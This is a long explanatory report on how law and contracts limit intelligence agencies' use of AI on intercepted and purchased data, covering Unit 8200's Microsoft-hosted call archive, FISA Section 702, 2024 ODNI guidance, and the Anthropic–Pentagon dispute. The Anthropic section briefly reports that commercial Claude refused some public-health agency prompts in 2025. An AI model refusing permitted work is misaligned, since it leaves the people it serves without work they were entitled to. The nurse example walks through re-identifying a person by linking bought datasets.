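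Ynet's *Microsoft changes its human rights policy following review of IDF’s use* reports that, according to people familiar with the inquiry, some employees in Tel Aviv felt torn between the company and the army. Several who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in the unit or were still reservists there.

That same month EFF, the American digital rights group, joined Amnesty International and three other organisations in asking Microsoft to publish its findings. In June the company released a short summary, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, which said that Covington's factual findings had not changed since September. Microsoft promised stricter reviews before it signs national-security contracts and pointed to a new channel for employees to raise concerns anonymously. It also said it would review how it manages staff with security clearances in certain countries,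 presumably because an employee who has promised a foreign army secrecy may be unable to tell head office what the army is doing. Microsoft still sells cloud and AI services, including translation, to the Israeli defence ministry.

### Who could have objected

International law gave the people on the recordings some protection. Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main treaty on these rights, forbids arbitrary or unlawful interference with a person's privacy and correspondence. Israel maintains that the treaty doesn't bind it in the occupied territories, but Human Rights Watch points out that the International Court of Justice rejected that position in a 2004 advisory opinion, which held that the treaty applies there alongside the law of occupation. The opinion didn't create a court where Palestinians whose calls are in the archive could bring claims.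 They can petition Israel's Supreme Court, but only if they know about the recordings, and Berger, a former clerk there, says it faces the same limits as courts elsewhere when national security is at stake.

The Knesset Intelligence Subcommittee oversees this kind of spying for Israel's parliament, and is among the bodies covered in the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Who Will Watch the Watchmen* (2024). Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza have no vote in Knesset elections, so they cannot vote its members out of office.

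In 2014, long before the model existed, 43 reservists of Unit 8200 signed an open letter refusing to take part in spying on Palestinians, International Business Times UK reported. According to Waters, an American legal writer who assessed the unit's practices under international law, they faced abuse and threats of prosecution, and nothing seems to have changed. Berger doubts that the army's internal checks work any better now. The unit also has strong incentives to collect more data because it failed to foresee the attack of October 2023.

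That left the supplier, Microsoft, which owned the servers and could switch off a service without asking a judge. Its terms of service prohibited mass surveillance of civilians. It also faced a legal risk, as Israel's own Justice Ministry had warned in 2022 that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains could lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel. But Microsoft's first inquiry found nothing wrong, and it acted only after journalists had told it where to look. Its shareholders put little pressure on it. Sixty investors holding $80 million in shares, a tiny fraction of the company, demanded a review in July 2025, and in December shareholders voted down a proposal to assess its human rights checks.

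Berger sees a danger in depending on suppliers, because a company that can stop an abusive programme can also stop a lawful one that protects people, and no public body supervises its choice. He also expects security agencies to rely less on foreign firms in response. Globes' reporting suggests that they could instead turn to suppliers that are less free to withdraw. Globes estimates that defence units have moved a significant part of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google, which keep the data in Israel and are believed to have signed agreements that make it hard for them to cancel.

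If Unit 8200 ran the language model on its own closed network, as planned, Microsoft's decision could not have affected the model. Deleting the recordings would not remove anything the model had memorised, either.

On 7 December 2026, two campaign groups asked the Dutch data protection authority to investigate Microsoft over Al Munasseq, an app through which Palestinians must request Israeli permits to work, travel for medical care or visit family. Anadolu Agency's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app* reports their claim that Microsoft servers in the Netherlands handle some of the app's security and authentication functions. The complaint is not about the call archive, but a data protection authority can order a company to show it personal data, which Microsoft's own investigators had chosen not to examine.

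## Which rules bind American agencies that train AI on intercepted communications?

No single law covers an American intelligence agency that wants to train a model on intercepted calls, as Unit 8200 did. The agency would have to apply two older sets of rules, Executive Order 12333 and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), with the help of a short guidance document from 2024. The rules mainly protect US persons, meaning American citizens, permanent residents and certain American organisations.

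### Executive Order 12333

Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981, is still the main authority for American intelligence work. Interception abroad that doesn't target Americans generally falls under this order alone, so no judge has to approve it. An agency may collect, keep or share information about US persons only under its own Attorney General guidelines, a set of procedures that the Attorney General has approved.

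The duties in the guidelines begin once an agency has "collected" information. The order doesn't define the word, but the guidelines do, and Tal Feldman, in *The Collection Fallacy* (2026), finds their definitions broadly alike. An agency has collected information when one of its components receives it. Data that only passes through a system doesn't count, and neither does information an officer looks at without saving or using it. An agency can therefore filter a stream of traffic and discard most of it before any duty applies.

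Feldman's example is the Defense Department's 2016 manual, which sets a five-year limit on keeping "unevaluated" information about US persons, meaning material that nobody has yet assessed against the standards for keeping it longer. During that time, only cleared staff who need the material for their mission may see it. An analyst who searches it must have a mission-related reason, keep the search narrow and justify it in writing. The department can generally share the material only with people who need it and have had the right training. Before it shares a large volume, senior leaders must certify that a smaller amount would not be enough.

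The order gives Americans no right to sue an agency that breaks these rules. FISA and the Privacy Act of 1974 do allow lawsuits, but a person has to find out about the interception first.

### Section 702 and the Americans in its databases

Ordinary FISA surveillance requires a court order for each target and probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, removed both requirements for foreigners whom the agencies reasonably believe to be outside the United States. Each year the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence submit a certification to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, whose orders are classified. The certification sets out how the agencies will choose targets, search the results, and limit how long they keep Americans' data and how widely they use and share it (known as minimisation).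 If the court approves, the agencies pick the targets themselves and direct American phone, email and cloud companies to hand over the targets' communications. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a note in the Texas Law Review, points out that almost everyone's online data is likely to pass through American infrastructure.

The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a summary by the news site anoni.net. Information about Americans enters the database through incidental collection, which a fact sheet from the House Intelligence Committee Democrats says happens only when a target is talking to an American or about one. Some 350,000 targets can communicate with a great many Americans, and the FBI can later search the database for a particular American without a warrant.

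By its own count, the FBI ran 119,383 such searches in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. The figure for 2024 may be too low. According to the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute that campaigns for tighter limits, Justice Department overseers discovered in August 2024 that the FBI was running a "filtering" tool. Nobody counted or tracked the searches for Americans that agents made with it. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, gives a less worrying account. It describes the tool as a dropdown menu for narrowing results, and cites a 2026 report in which the federal privacy oversight board found 98.5 per cent compliance with the newest search rules.

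Defenders of these searches argue that the government needs no warrant to read what it already lawfully holds. CSIS's *Section 702* compares the searches to the FBI obtaining a suspect's tax returns from the tax authority, and notes that the surveillance court has held four times that they are not separate events under the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches. A federal trial court in New York took the opposite view of certain searches in a terrorism case, which the Congressional Research Service covers in *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026). If the defenders are right, an agency would probably not need a warrant to train a model on the same messages. But these rulings all concerned searches, and a court might treat training differently.

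### An expired law and continuing collection

Congress extended Section 702 by 45 days at the end of April 2026 (The Intercept, 2026), and it expired on 12 June. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, writes that Democratic support for another renewal collapsed after the extension because President Trump had picked Bill Pulte, a loyalist mortgage official, to temporarily lead the intelligence director's office.

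Collection continued because of a transition clause. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that any order, authorisation or directive issued before the expiry stays in force until its own end date. The surveillance court had approved a one-year certification in March, so the agencies can keep collecting until 17 March 2027. Companies must still comply. They can challenge a directive before the court, but the court can also compel them and hold them in contempt. In 2008 it read a similar transition clause in an earlier law the same way.

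If Congress does nothing, the agencies will generally need a court order for each target after March. Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairmen of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees, have urged the administration to draft an executive order "if necessary" to fill the gap. Relying on an executive order could leave the surveillance without its yearly court review.

In November the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the CIA director asked Congress to restore the law. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reported a plan to attach it to the yearly defence policy bill, which Congress almost always passes. Democrats had just won both chambers in the midterms, but some wanted the vote before their majority took over. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, argued that "it's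 going to be a very different 702" if Congress waits until next year. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat and the law's most persistent critic, wants to wait for that reason, and told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform. Twenty-seven groups signed a letter against using the defence bill, according to Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026). As of 18 November, negotiators hadn't settled whether the bill would restore the law.

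An end to the certification would stop new collection, but it would not by itself empty the databases.

### The secret opinion of March 2026

The surveillance court approved the extra year on 17 March 2026 but also criticised how the agencies search for Americans. The administration has released none of the opinion, so all accounts of it are second-hand. The American Prospect (2026) cites The New York Times, which obtained unclassified talking points that the administration had sent to Congress. According to these, the agencies must "re-engineer the filter tools" to comply with the rules on searches for Americans' information. According to a WIRED report, summarised by the website VPNLab in *Senators* (2026), analysts could use the filters to pull out Americans' messages without the approvals, written justifications or records that the law requires. Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over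 a Surveillance Law* (2026) explains that they did this by narrowing results they already had, without specifically searching for a target.

None of these accounts describes the filters as AI, but the court was dealing with software that picks out an American's messages without anyone typing that person's name. Language models are likely to make this problem common.

The dispute over publishing the opinion has outlasted the extension. Cotton and Mark Warner, the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked for its release within 15 days in a letter reproduced in *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate* (2026), published by Senator Wyden's office. The administration refused. Wyden (2026) then told his fellow senators that the opinion describes "serious abuses" and referred them to a classified letter with the details. In an April speech,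 he had cited press reports that the government was appealing the ruling.

The government has promised in its own documents to review such opinions within 180 days, a period that ended on 13 September. It had roughly kept to that schedule a year earlier, when the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2025) published the court's March 2025 opinion with redactions. Laperruque (2026) argues in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* that the administration is now breaking the law. On 24 November EPIC, an American privacy group, sued for the unpublished opinion under the Freedom of Information Act.

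Wyden also warns of a second classified opinion, about how the government interprets Section 702. Mother Jones notes that some reporters have confused the two. A lawyer outside the government who wanted to know what Section 702 permits today would therefore lack at least two documents.

### What the 2024 guidance requires

The *Common Intelligence Community Interim Guidance*, which ODNI published in November 2024, was the first attempt to apply the Attorney General guidelines to foundation models. It doesn't replace any existing rule, but Feldman thinks agencies treat such guidance as nearly mandatory.

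Under the guidance, an agency "acquires" a model if it gets access on terms different from the public's, for example by running a copy on a government server. Commercial models have usually been trained on a great deal of personal data, but under the guidance, buying one generally doesn't count as collecting that data. Whether it does depends mainly on whether the agency can access the training data in its original form, including by reverse engineering, and whether it has the authority and the intention to do so. An agency that could extract someone's address from a model, but doesn't intend to, has probably not collected it. The agency must also look into the training data as far as is practicable, and weigh the model's value against its risks.

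Fine-tuning on intercepts is different because the agency uses information it collected itself. It must follow its Attorney General guidelines, including "where applicable" the rules on use, querying, retention and sharing. It needs an authorised purpose and must settle these matters before training starts, where appropriate with its lawyers, chief AI officer and privacy officials. If the material comes from FISA surveillance, which includes Section 702, the agency should not proceed without coordinating with the Justice Department and ODNI, both of which are in the executive branch. The guidance does not ban training on intercepted communications.

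The same paragraph covers attaching a database to a model, and the same duties apply. These duties are much easier to meet in practice, because staff can still delete a record or block access to it.

Prompting an AI model can count as collection. If the model returns information that the agency does not currently hold, and an analyst copies, saves or uses it, the agency should presume it has collected that information. This applies when a commercial chatbot reproduces a private person's details from its training data. If the agency already has the information, the prompt normally collects nothing new. Either way, the usual limits apply to whatever the analyst keeps.

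When an agency has fine-tuned a model on data collected under Executive Order 12333, the order's query rules also apply to prompts. An analyst who asks such a model about an American would have to justify the question as if searching the original files. For prompts designed to return information about Americans, the agency only has to consider what records, if any, to keep.

The guidance does not authorise an agency to share a model trained on its intercepts with another agency or with anyone outside the intelligence community. Each proposal to do so needs separate consideration. This could affect the Pentagon's plan to train military versions of commercial models on classified data, since most of the armed forces are not part of the intelligence community. If the data included NSA intercepts, an ordinary command could not receive a copy of the model without the proposal first being considered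 separately.

Government lawyers were supposed to review the guidance every six months from October 2024, so a fourth review was due in October 2026. Feldman wrote earlier in the year that no revision had been made public. In July, the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community* web page still listed the 2024 text. But the page is weak evidence that the text is fully in force, because it also listed the Biden administration's framework for AI in national security, which *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* (Patel, 2026) describes as rescinded. The guidance relies on that framework throughout, including when an agency must decide whether to buy a model.

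The end of the framework doesn't affect the duties under the Attorney General guidelines. A statute summarised in PolicyRisk's *Title 50 War and National Defense* also requires the intelligence director to maintain AI policies and review them at least once a year. The lawyers may have secretly revised the guidance.

### One email, from interception to deletion

Suppose that in January 2025 the NSA, a Defense Department agency, is targeting a pump supplier in Turkey under Executive Order 12333 and intercepts, abroad, an email to the supplier from an engineer in Ohio. The NSA has collected the email as soon as it receives and stores it. The five-year period then starts, because the engineer is a US person and nobody has assessed her message.

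In 2027 the NSA wants to fine-tune a model on a large batch of intercepts that includes the email. Its lawyers have to find an authorised purpose and check the plan against the guidelines. If the email had come through Section 702 instead, the Justice Department and ODNI would also be involved and the court-approved minimisation rules would apply, but still nobody would have to tell the engineer.

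An analyst then asks the model about the engineer by name. This counts as a query, so the analyst needs a written, mission-related reason. The answer is not new collection, because the NSA still has the email, but the usual limits apply if the answer is saved. If the FBI asks for a copy of the model, the guidance does not authorise the NSA to hand it over, and the two agencies must seek separate approval.

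By January 2030 nobody has assessed the email, so the NSA has to delete it. Removing it from the database and the training files is simple, but training on it has already changed the model's weights, and the guidance has no clause on whether the agency must delete the model as well.

In Feldman's reading, a fine-tuned model inherits the restrictions on its training data, so the NSA might have to discard the whole model or retrain it without the email. In a second reading, the limit applies to records, and model weights are not a record. The words "where applicable" leave some room for the second reading. Feldman considers it hard to sustain, because the agencies "must comply" with their guidelines and a cautious legal department will choose the stricter view. That is plausible, but a legal department under pressure to keep a useful model running might be less cautious, and outsiders can't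 see which view it took.

The strict reading would be almost unworkable for a large collection of unassessed messages. Messages that arrive on different days reach the limit on different days, so the NSA might have to retrain its model every day. An agency could avoid this by training only on messages that its staff have assessed and decided to keep.

If the model has memorised the email, it could reproduce it in 2031, when the NSA no longer holds a copy. An analyst who saves that output has presumably collected the email anew. But the guidance also exempts information that an agency "already has collected", and the NSA had already collected this email once. If saving the output counts as new collection, the agency could keep the email for another five years, even though it had been required to delete it.

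If the NSA had attached the intercepts to the model as a database, deleting the record would have stopped the model from retrieving the email. Only the answers and reports that analysts had saved would remain, and separate limits apply to those.

### Do the rules push agencies towards opaque models?

Feldman, a law student at Yale, argues that the guidelines rest on the mistaken assumption that information comes in separate records that an agency can find, share and delete. A model doesn't normally keep such records, so nobody can reliably remove one email from it, share only part of it, or look up a file in it. If every user needed permission to see the entire training set, hardly anyone could use the model.

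Feldman fears that agencies will respond by avoiding fine-tuning. They have few legal duties if they buy a commercial model trained on vast amounts of personal data, provided they can't access that data, but all the duties apply if they train their own, more carefully built model on intercepts. He thinks this favours products whose training data and reasoning the agencies usually can't inspect, and makes them dependent on suppliers with other interests. It also favours databases attached to a model, which he thinks are slower and may perform less well than a model trained for the task.

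As a short-term remedy, Feldman proposes a safe harbour that would exempt models from the duties written for databases if they meet set conditions. An agency would have to show that its model doesn't reproduce training records, let testers try to extract private data from it, and filter personal details out of its answers. The agency could also use differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to limit how much any one record affects the weights. In the longer run, Feldman wants the Attorney General guidelines to distinguish storing a document from learning from it, so that the rules apply to what users can see.

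The argument is convincing on deletion. It is much less convincing on queries, because an agency can log every prompt and require a reason for it, whatever happens inside the model. On access, the argument's strength is somewhere in between, because an agency can't share only part of a model but can restrict the whole model to a small group.

Feldman also exaggerates when he concludes that agencies "will be unable to train or fine-tune models internally". The duties apply only when the training data includes information that the guidelines cover, such as data about US persons. His own example of successful fine-tuning, Defense Llama, already runs on classified networks. It is a version of Meta's model that Scale AI trained on military doctrine and humanitarian law. The guidance does make it difficult to train on Americans' emails, but that obstacle is much smaller than he suggests and arguably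 intended.

### Patel's case that AI weakens the safeguards

Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center worries that the same rules won't restrain the agencies enough. She thinks language models erode the protections for Americans even if an agency follows every written procedure.

Her first example is the five-year limit, which applies to material that nobody has assessed. Analysts may now be more inclined to mark a message as potentially valuable because they think a model could find connections in it that a human reader would miss. Much less material would then reach the limit. This also weakens one solution to the problem of the Ohio engineer's email. An agency that trains only on assessed messages avoids the deletion problem, but it then has a reason to assess and keep as many messages as possible.

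Patel's second concern is that a model could undo masking. Intelligence reports usually replace an American's name with a label such as "USP1", and a reader who wants the name has to ask the agency that wrote the report, which records the request and its decision. A model that reads several reports together may work out who the person is without anyone making a request, so there may be no record.

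Her argument about queries bears most directly on Feldman's proposal. The Section 702 rules on Americans apply when an analyst enters a search term that identifies one, such as a name or email address. A language model matches text by meaning, so if an analyst asks who is organising a protest, it can return the name of someone whose messages never contain the word "protest". The analyst hasn't typed that person's name and may not have known it. The reported objection in the March 2026 opinion was to a cruder version of this.

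Feldman would base the rules on what the user sees, and a filter that removed personal details from answers would deal with some of these cases. But intelligence agencies want a model that can name foreign suspects, so the filter would have to tell Americans from foreigners, often from a few messages. Tests for memorisation wouldn't help much either, because they check whether a model repeats its training data, whereas Patel is worried about what it can infer. In a secret programme, the agency would also largely be testing itself. The FBI's filtering tool shows that a system can go uncounted until someone from another office finds it.

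Patel's argument also has limits. Her point about queries applies equally to a model with an attached database, so it gives no reason to prefer that design to fine-tuning. Even without a model, analysts could search by topic and come across an American by accident. Her examples show what the technology makes possible, but she doesn't document a case in which an agency used a model to evade the rules. Models could even improve record-keeping if agencies kept every prompt and every search the software ran in response.

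She adds that the models are unreliable and that it can be impossible to trace an answer to a source, although intelligence standards require finished reports to cite sources that a reader can check. Patel accepts that databases attached to the models might help with this, but the government hasn't disclosed whether it uses them for that purpose.

The two writers agree that rules made for databases fit language models badly, and their remedies could be combined. A safe harbour might excuse an agency from destroying a model over one expired email if outside testers had shown that nobody could recover the message, but the agency should still have to justify and record questions that lead to an American. Models make such questions easier to ask, and software can log them. Patel wants Congress to make agencies show that their limits on retention, masking and queries still work when they use these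 models. An executive order or guidance document could require the same, but a later administration could withdraw it, as happened to the framework on which the 2024 guidance relies.

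## What limits the use of bought and pooled data?

American agencies generally need a warrant to make a phone company hand over a suspect's location history, but they usually don't need one to buy a similar record from a data broker. Critics call this the data broker loophole. The Defense Department's 2016 manual on intelligence activities treats anything the public can get by subscription or purchase as publicly available.

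### From a weather app to an agency

A weather app asks for a phone's location to show the local forecast. The app often contains code from an advertising firm that sends the location on with the phone's advertising identifier, a string of characters that is the same for many apps on the phone. Data can also leak through advertising auctions. Just before an advert appears, an exchange sends many possible bidders a description of the user, often including the identifier and an approximate location. Only one bidder wins the slot, but all of them receive the description and some keep it.

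Brokers combine these feeds with browsing records and loyalty-card purchases, and sell the result to advertisers, investors and government contractors. An agency typically pays for a search tool that lets an analyst draw a shape on a map, see which phones were there on a given day, and trace one of them to where it is kept overnight. The phone's owner once tapped "allow", probably without expecting an agency to search the data.

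Agencies have admitted buying such data. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Wyden's office in January 2021 that it bought phone location data, some of it from phones in the United States. In a letter that Wyden published in January 2024, the NSA confirmed buying records of which computers inside the country had connected to each other, but not of what they had sent.

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 forbids phone and internet companies to give the government customer records without legal process. But the Act lets them pass records other than message content to private buyers, and it doesn't cover most data brokers. Scott (2026), in *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data*, adds that Congress banned the bulk collection of domestic records under FISA in 2015, but that agencies can get round the ban by buying the records. Scott runs the surveillance programme at EPIC, which campaigns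 to close this loophole.

### Carpenter v. United States

For decades the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment does not protect information people voluntarily give to a business, such as the phone numbers they dial. The Court limited that rule in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). The FBI had used a court order, which required less evidence than a warrant, to get location records on Timothy Carpenter, a robbery suspect, from his phone companies. The records covered 127 days and contained 12,898 location points.

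By five votes to four, the Court ruled that this was a search and that the government generally needs a warrant for such records. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that people carry their phones everywhere and that a phone records its location without the owner doing anything, so the owner hasn't really chosen to share it. The records also let the police trace the past movements of almost anyone. He called the decision narrow, left the older rule in place for ordinary business records, and said the Court was not considering collection for national security.

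Agencies read *Carpenter* as covering only data that the government compels a company to hand over. The Defense Intelligence Agency wrote in 2021 that it didn't think the ruling required a warrant for purchases. On this reading, officials may buy what any company could buy, because the broker sells willingly. Defenders can add that brokers' data usually comes without names, and that users can switch off an app's access to their location but can't stop a phone from contacting a mast.

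The rival reading is based on what the government learns. Records of four months of someone's movements reveal the same things whether an agency forces a company to hand them over or buys them, and the person tracked hasn't sold anything. This reading fits Roberts's reasons better, but the agencies' reading relies on the facts of the case, in which nobody bought anything, so *Carpenter* alone doesn't settle the question. Few people can challenge a purchase in court, because the agency has no general duty to tell people it has bought their data.

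### One nurse in four datasets

Removing names from data gives the people in it little protection. In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied the phone records of 1.5 million people and found that four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95 per cent of them.

Suppose an agency buys location data for a town with 50,000 phones. Twenty of the phones spend most nights in one block of flats, and three of those spend their working hours at the county hospital. A second file lists loyalty-card purchases by card number, and one card has been used to buy prenatal vitamins. That card was used at a pharmacy, a petrol station and a garden centre at times when the same one of the three phones was there and the other two were not, so the card and the phone probably belong to the same person.

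The card record contains a scrambled version of an email address. A third file, of browsing records, contains the same scrambled address and shows visits to the websites of a church choir and several immigration lawyers. The fourth file, from a people-search company, lists the residents of the block, only one of whom is a nurse. By combining the four files, the agency has learned her name, employer and probable religion, and has reason to think that she is pregnant and worried about somebody's immigration status.

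Ordinary database software can match identical codes, and investigators have long done the rest by hand for important suspects. A language model can write the searches, read the choir's newsletter, guess that two differently spelled addresses are the same, and summarise the results, all of which used to need a person. It can then repeat this for the other 49,999 phones for the cost of the computing. It can also be wrong, for example if the nurse had lent her card to a pregnant sister, and a fluent summary would hide how weak that link was.

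AI makes old purchasing rules matter more, mainly because it reduces the labour of analysis, which used to protect people whom no agency had a particular reason to investigate. Patel (2026), in *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, warns that the Pentagon could use its commercial language models to analyse Americans' data in this way.

### Records the government already holds

Agencies also hold tax returns, benefit claims and medical bills that they don't need to buy. The Privacy Act of 1974 forbids a federal agency to disclose a record about a citizen or permanent resident without that person's written consent, but it has twelve exceptions. One lets staff of the same agency see a record if they need it for their work, and another covers written requests from law enforcement bodies. The broadest covers "routine use", which means any use that is compatible with the purpose of collection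 and appears in a notice that the agency itself writes and publishes in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

In March 2025 President Trump ordered agency heads to give designated officials full access to unclassified records and to remove barriers to sharing them. The stated aim was to find waste and fraud. Separate databases make this harder because, for example, one agency may not notice that it is paying someone whom another has recorded as dead. Opponents objected that the government was now using people's details for a purpose other than the one for which they had provided them.

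In April 2025 a federal judge barred staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, from accessing personal records at the Social Security Administration. The Supreme Court lifted the ban in June while the case continued. In January 2026 the Justice Department corrected its earlier statements to the court and admitted that members of the team had shared data through an outside server that the Social Security Administration hadn't approved.

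Tax records have their own, stricter confidentiality law. In April 2025 the tax authority agreed to give immigration officers the addresses of people they were seeking. One judge declined to block the agreement in May, but another stopped the sharing in November and found in February 2026 that the authority had broken the confidentiality law more than 42,000 times. By then the immigration service had the addresses. The second judge could count the violations because the tax law sets out what a request must contain, whereas the Privacy Act leaves room for an agency to argue about what is "compatible". Neither case was about AI, but a pool of this kind would give a model far more data than the nurse's four files, and the names would already be attached.

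### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

A dispute over bought data also reportedly ended the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic. According to a New York Times report that Scott quotes, the government wanted Anthropic to allow analysis of "unclassified, commercial bulk data on Americans", such as location and browsing records.

The best public account of the rest is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which draws on emails and sworn statements from both sides. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national-security customers. Its terms allowed offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

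In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told the company to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI allows a kind of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that the company's model, Claude, might gather more information about Americans than its user intended. He also thought Claude was too unreliable to be used for autonomous killing. The company accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

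Hegseth called these concerns "understandable" at a meeting on 24 February but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, later gave a more specific reason, saying that Anthropic had told the Pentagon in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to request an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, although Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to it.

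The Pentagon has a strong case that it shouldn't have to ask a supplier for permission in the middle of a battle. That case is much weaker for bought data, because an agency that wants to analyse a year of Americans' browsing records has time to ask for permission first.

At the February meeting Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do business with the company. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) notes that the government had never applied this designation to an American company before. On 4 March, the day Anthropic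 received the formal letter, Michael was still emailing Amodei about contract wording and told him "we are very close here".

### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had relied on two supply-chain laws, and Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had misused a law aimed at sabotage by adversaries. Michael's four-page memo had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, but undisputed evidence showed that the company can't access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Lin added that the Pentagon remains free to choose another supplier.

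The federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the designation under the other law. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude could be unreliable in military operations because of its built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute. The majority also rejected the free speech and due process claims. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk.

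The majority's worry about reliability has some basis. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. But the agency wasn't using Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. If a tool sometimes refuses a task, the government has good reason to buy a different one but much less reason to label the supplier a security threat, so Henderson's reading seems better on that point.

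Judge Lin's ruling was still in effect when the appeals court decided the other case. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear that case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in mid-November. Later that month, Vincent reported that 17 former officials from both parties backed the request and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors". Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Even if Anthropic wins, Claude might not return to the Pentagon's classified systems, since the move to other models was nearly complete by September.

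### What other companies accepted

OpenAI signed a deal for classified networks on 27 February, the day of Trump's order. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes terms that let the Pentagon use the models "for all lawful purposes". The first version of the deal also ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, in line with existing law. OpenAI said the Pentagon already considered mass domestic surveillance illegal. But if the law allows an agency to buy location histories, a promise to obey the law doesn't stop the agency from analysing them.

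After a public backlash, OpenAI announced further wording on 2 March. It forbids deliberately tracking Americans, including with commercially acquired personal data, and states that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported a day later that the parties hadn't yet signed the change.

A former Pentagon official, quoted anonymously by The Intercept (2026), called the word "intentional" a "get out of jail free card". If an analyst loaded a city's location data into a model to look for one foreign spy, and the model mapped the habits of thousands of residents in the process, the Pentagon could say it never intended to watch them. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, also distrusts the wording, but Anthropic partly funds the political group he co-founded.

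OpenAI claims its limits are easier to enforce than Anthropic's. It runs its own safety software on the cloud that hosts the models, and has engineers with security clearances working alongside the military. This would be an advantage, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its terms and couldn't see what the Pentagon typed into Claude. Claude Gov gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores.

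Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, counted seven companies in the classified-network agreements of 1 May, which allowed "any lawful use". Unnamed officials quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer said that the NSA's contract with Anthropic, still unsigned in May, left those words out and would ensure that nobody used the model on Americans' data. They said the White House wanted other companies to follow this contract. The spy agencies were comfortable with the limit because the law already restricts their collection on Americans.

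It is unclear how the NSA would apply the contract's wording on "Americans' data". Its databases contain Americans' incidentally collected messages, and analysts don't always know who is American. Scott mentions a New Yorker story suggesting that Anthropic had been willing to let its tools analyse Section 702 data, which includes such messages. If both reports are right, "Americans' data" must have a narrower meaning in the contract than in ordinary speech.

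### Can a contract do the work of a statute?

Unlike statutes, these contracts are public only in part. The NSA's contract is classified. In the OpenAI amendment that Biddle obtained, officials had blacked out the whole section on "System Oversight". The papers released on Google and xAI had no such section.

Even the parties to a contract can have trouble identifying its text. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a document that called for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". A Justice Department lawyer confirmed the document was the signed contract, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and eventually said it wasn't the final version. OpenAI says it rejected the wording. Neither side gave the reporters the full contract.

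Enforcement depends on the supplier. The nurse in the example isn't a party to any of these agreements, so she would struggle to sue over a breach even if she learned of one. OpenAI says it could terminate its contract if the Pentagon broke the terms. But it would have to notice the breach and be willing to give up the income, and the department has several other suppliers. A company that objects may also fear a supply-risk ban like the one imposed on Anthropic. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic argues the appeals ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

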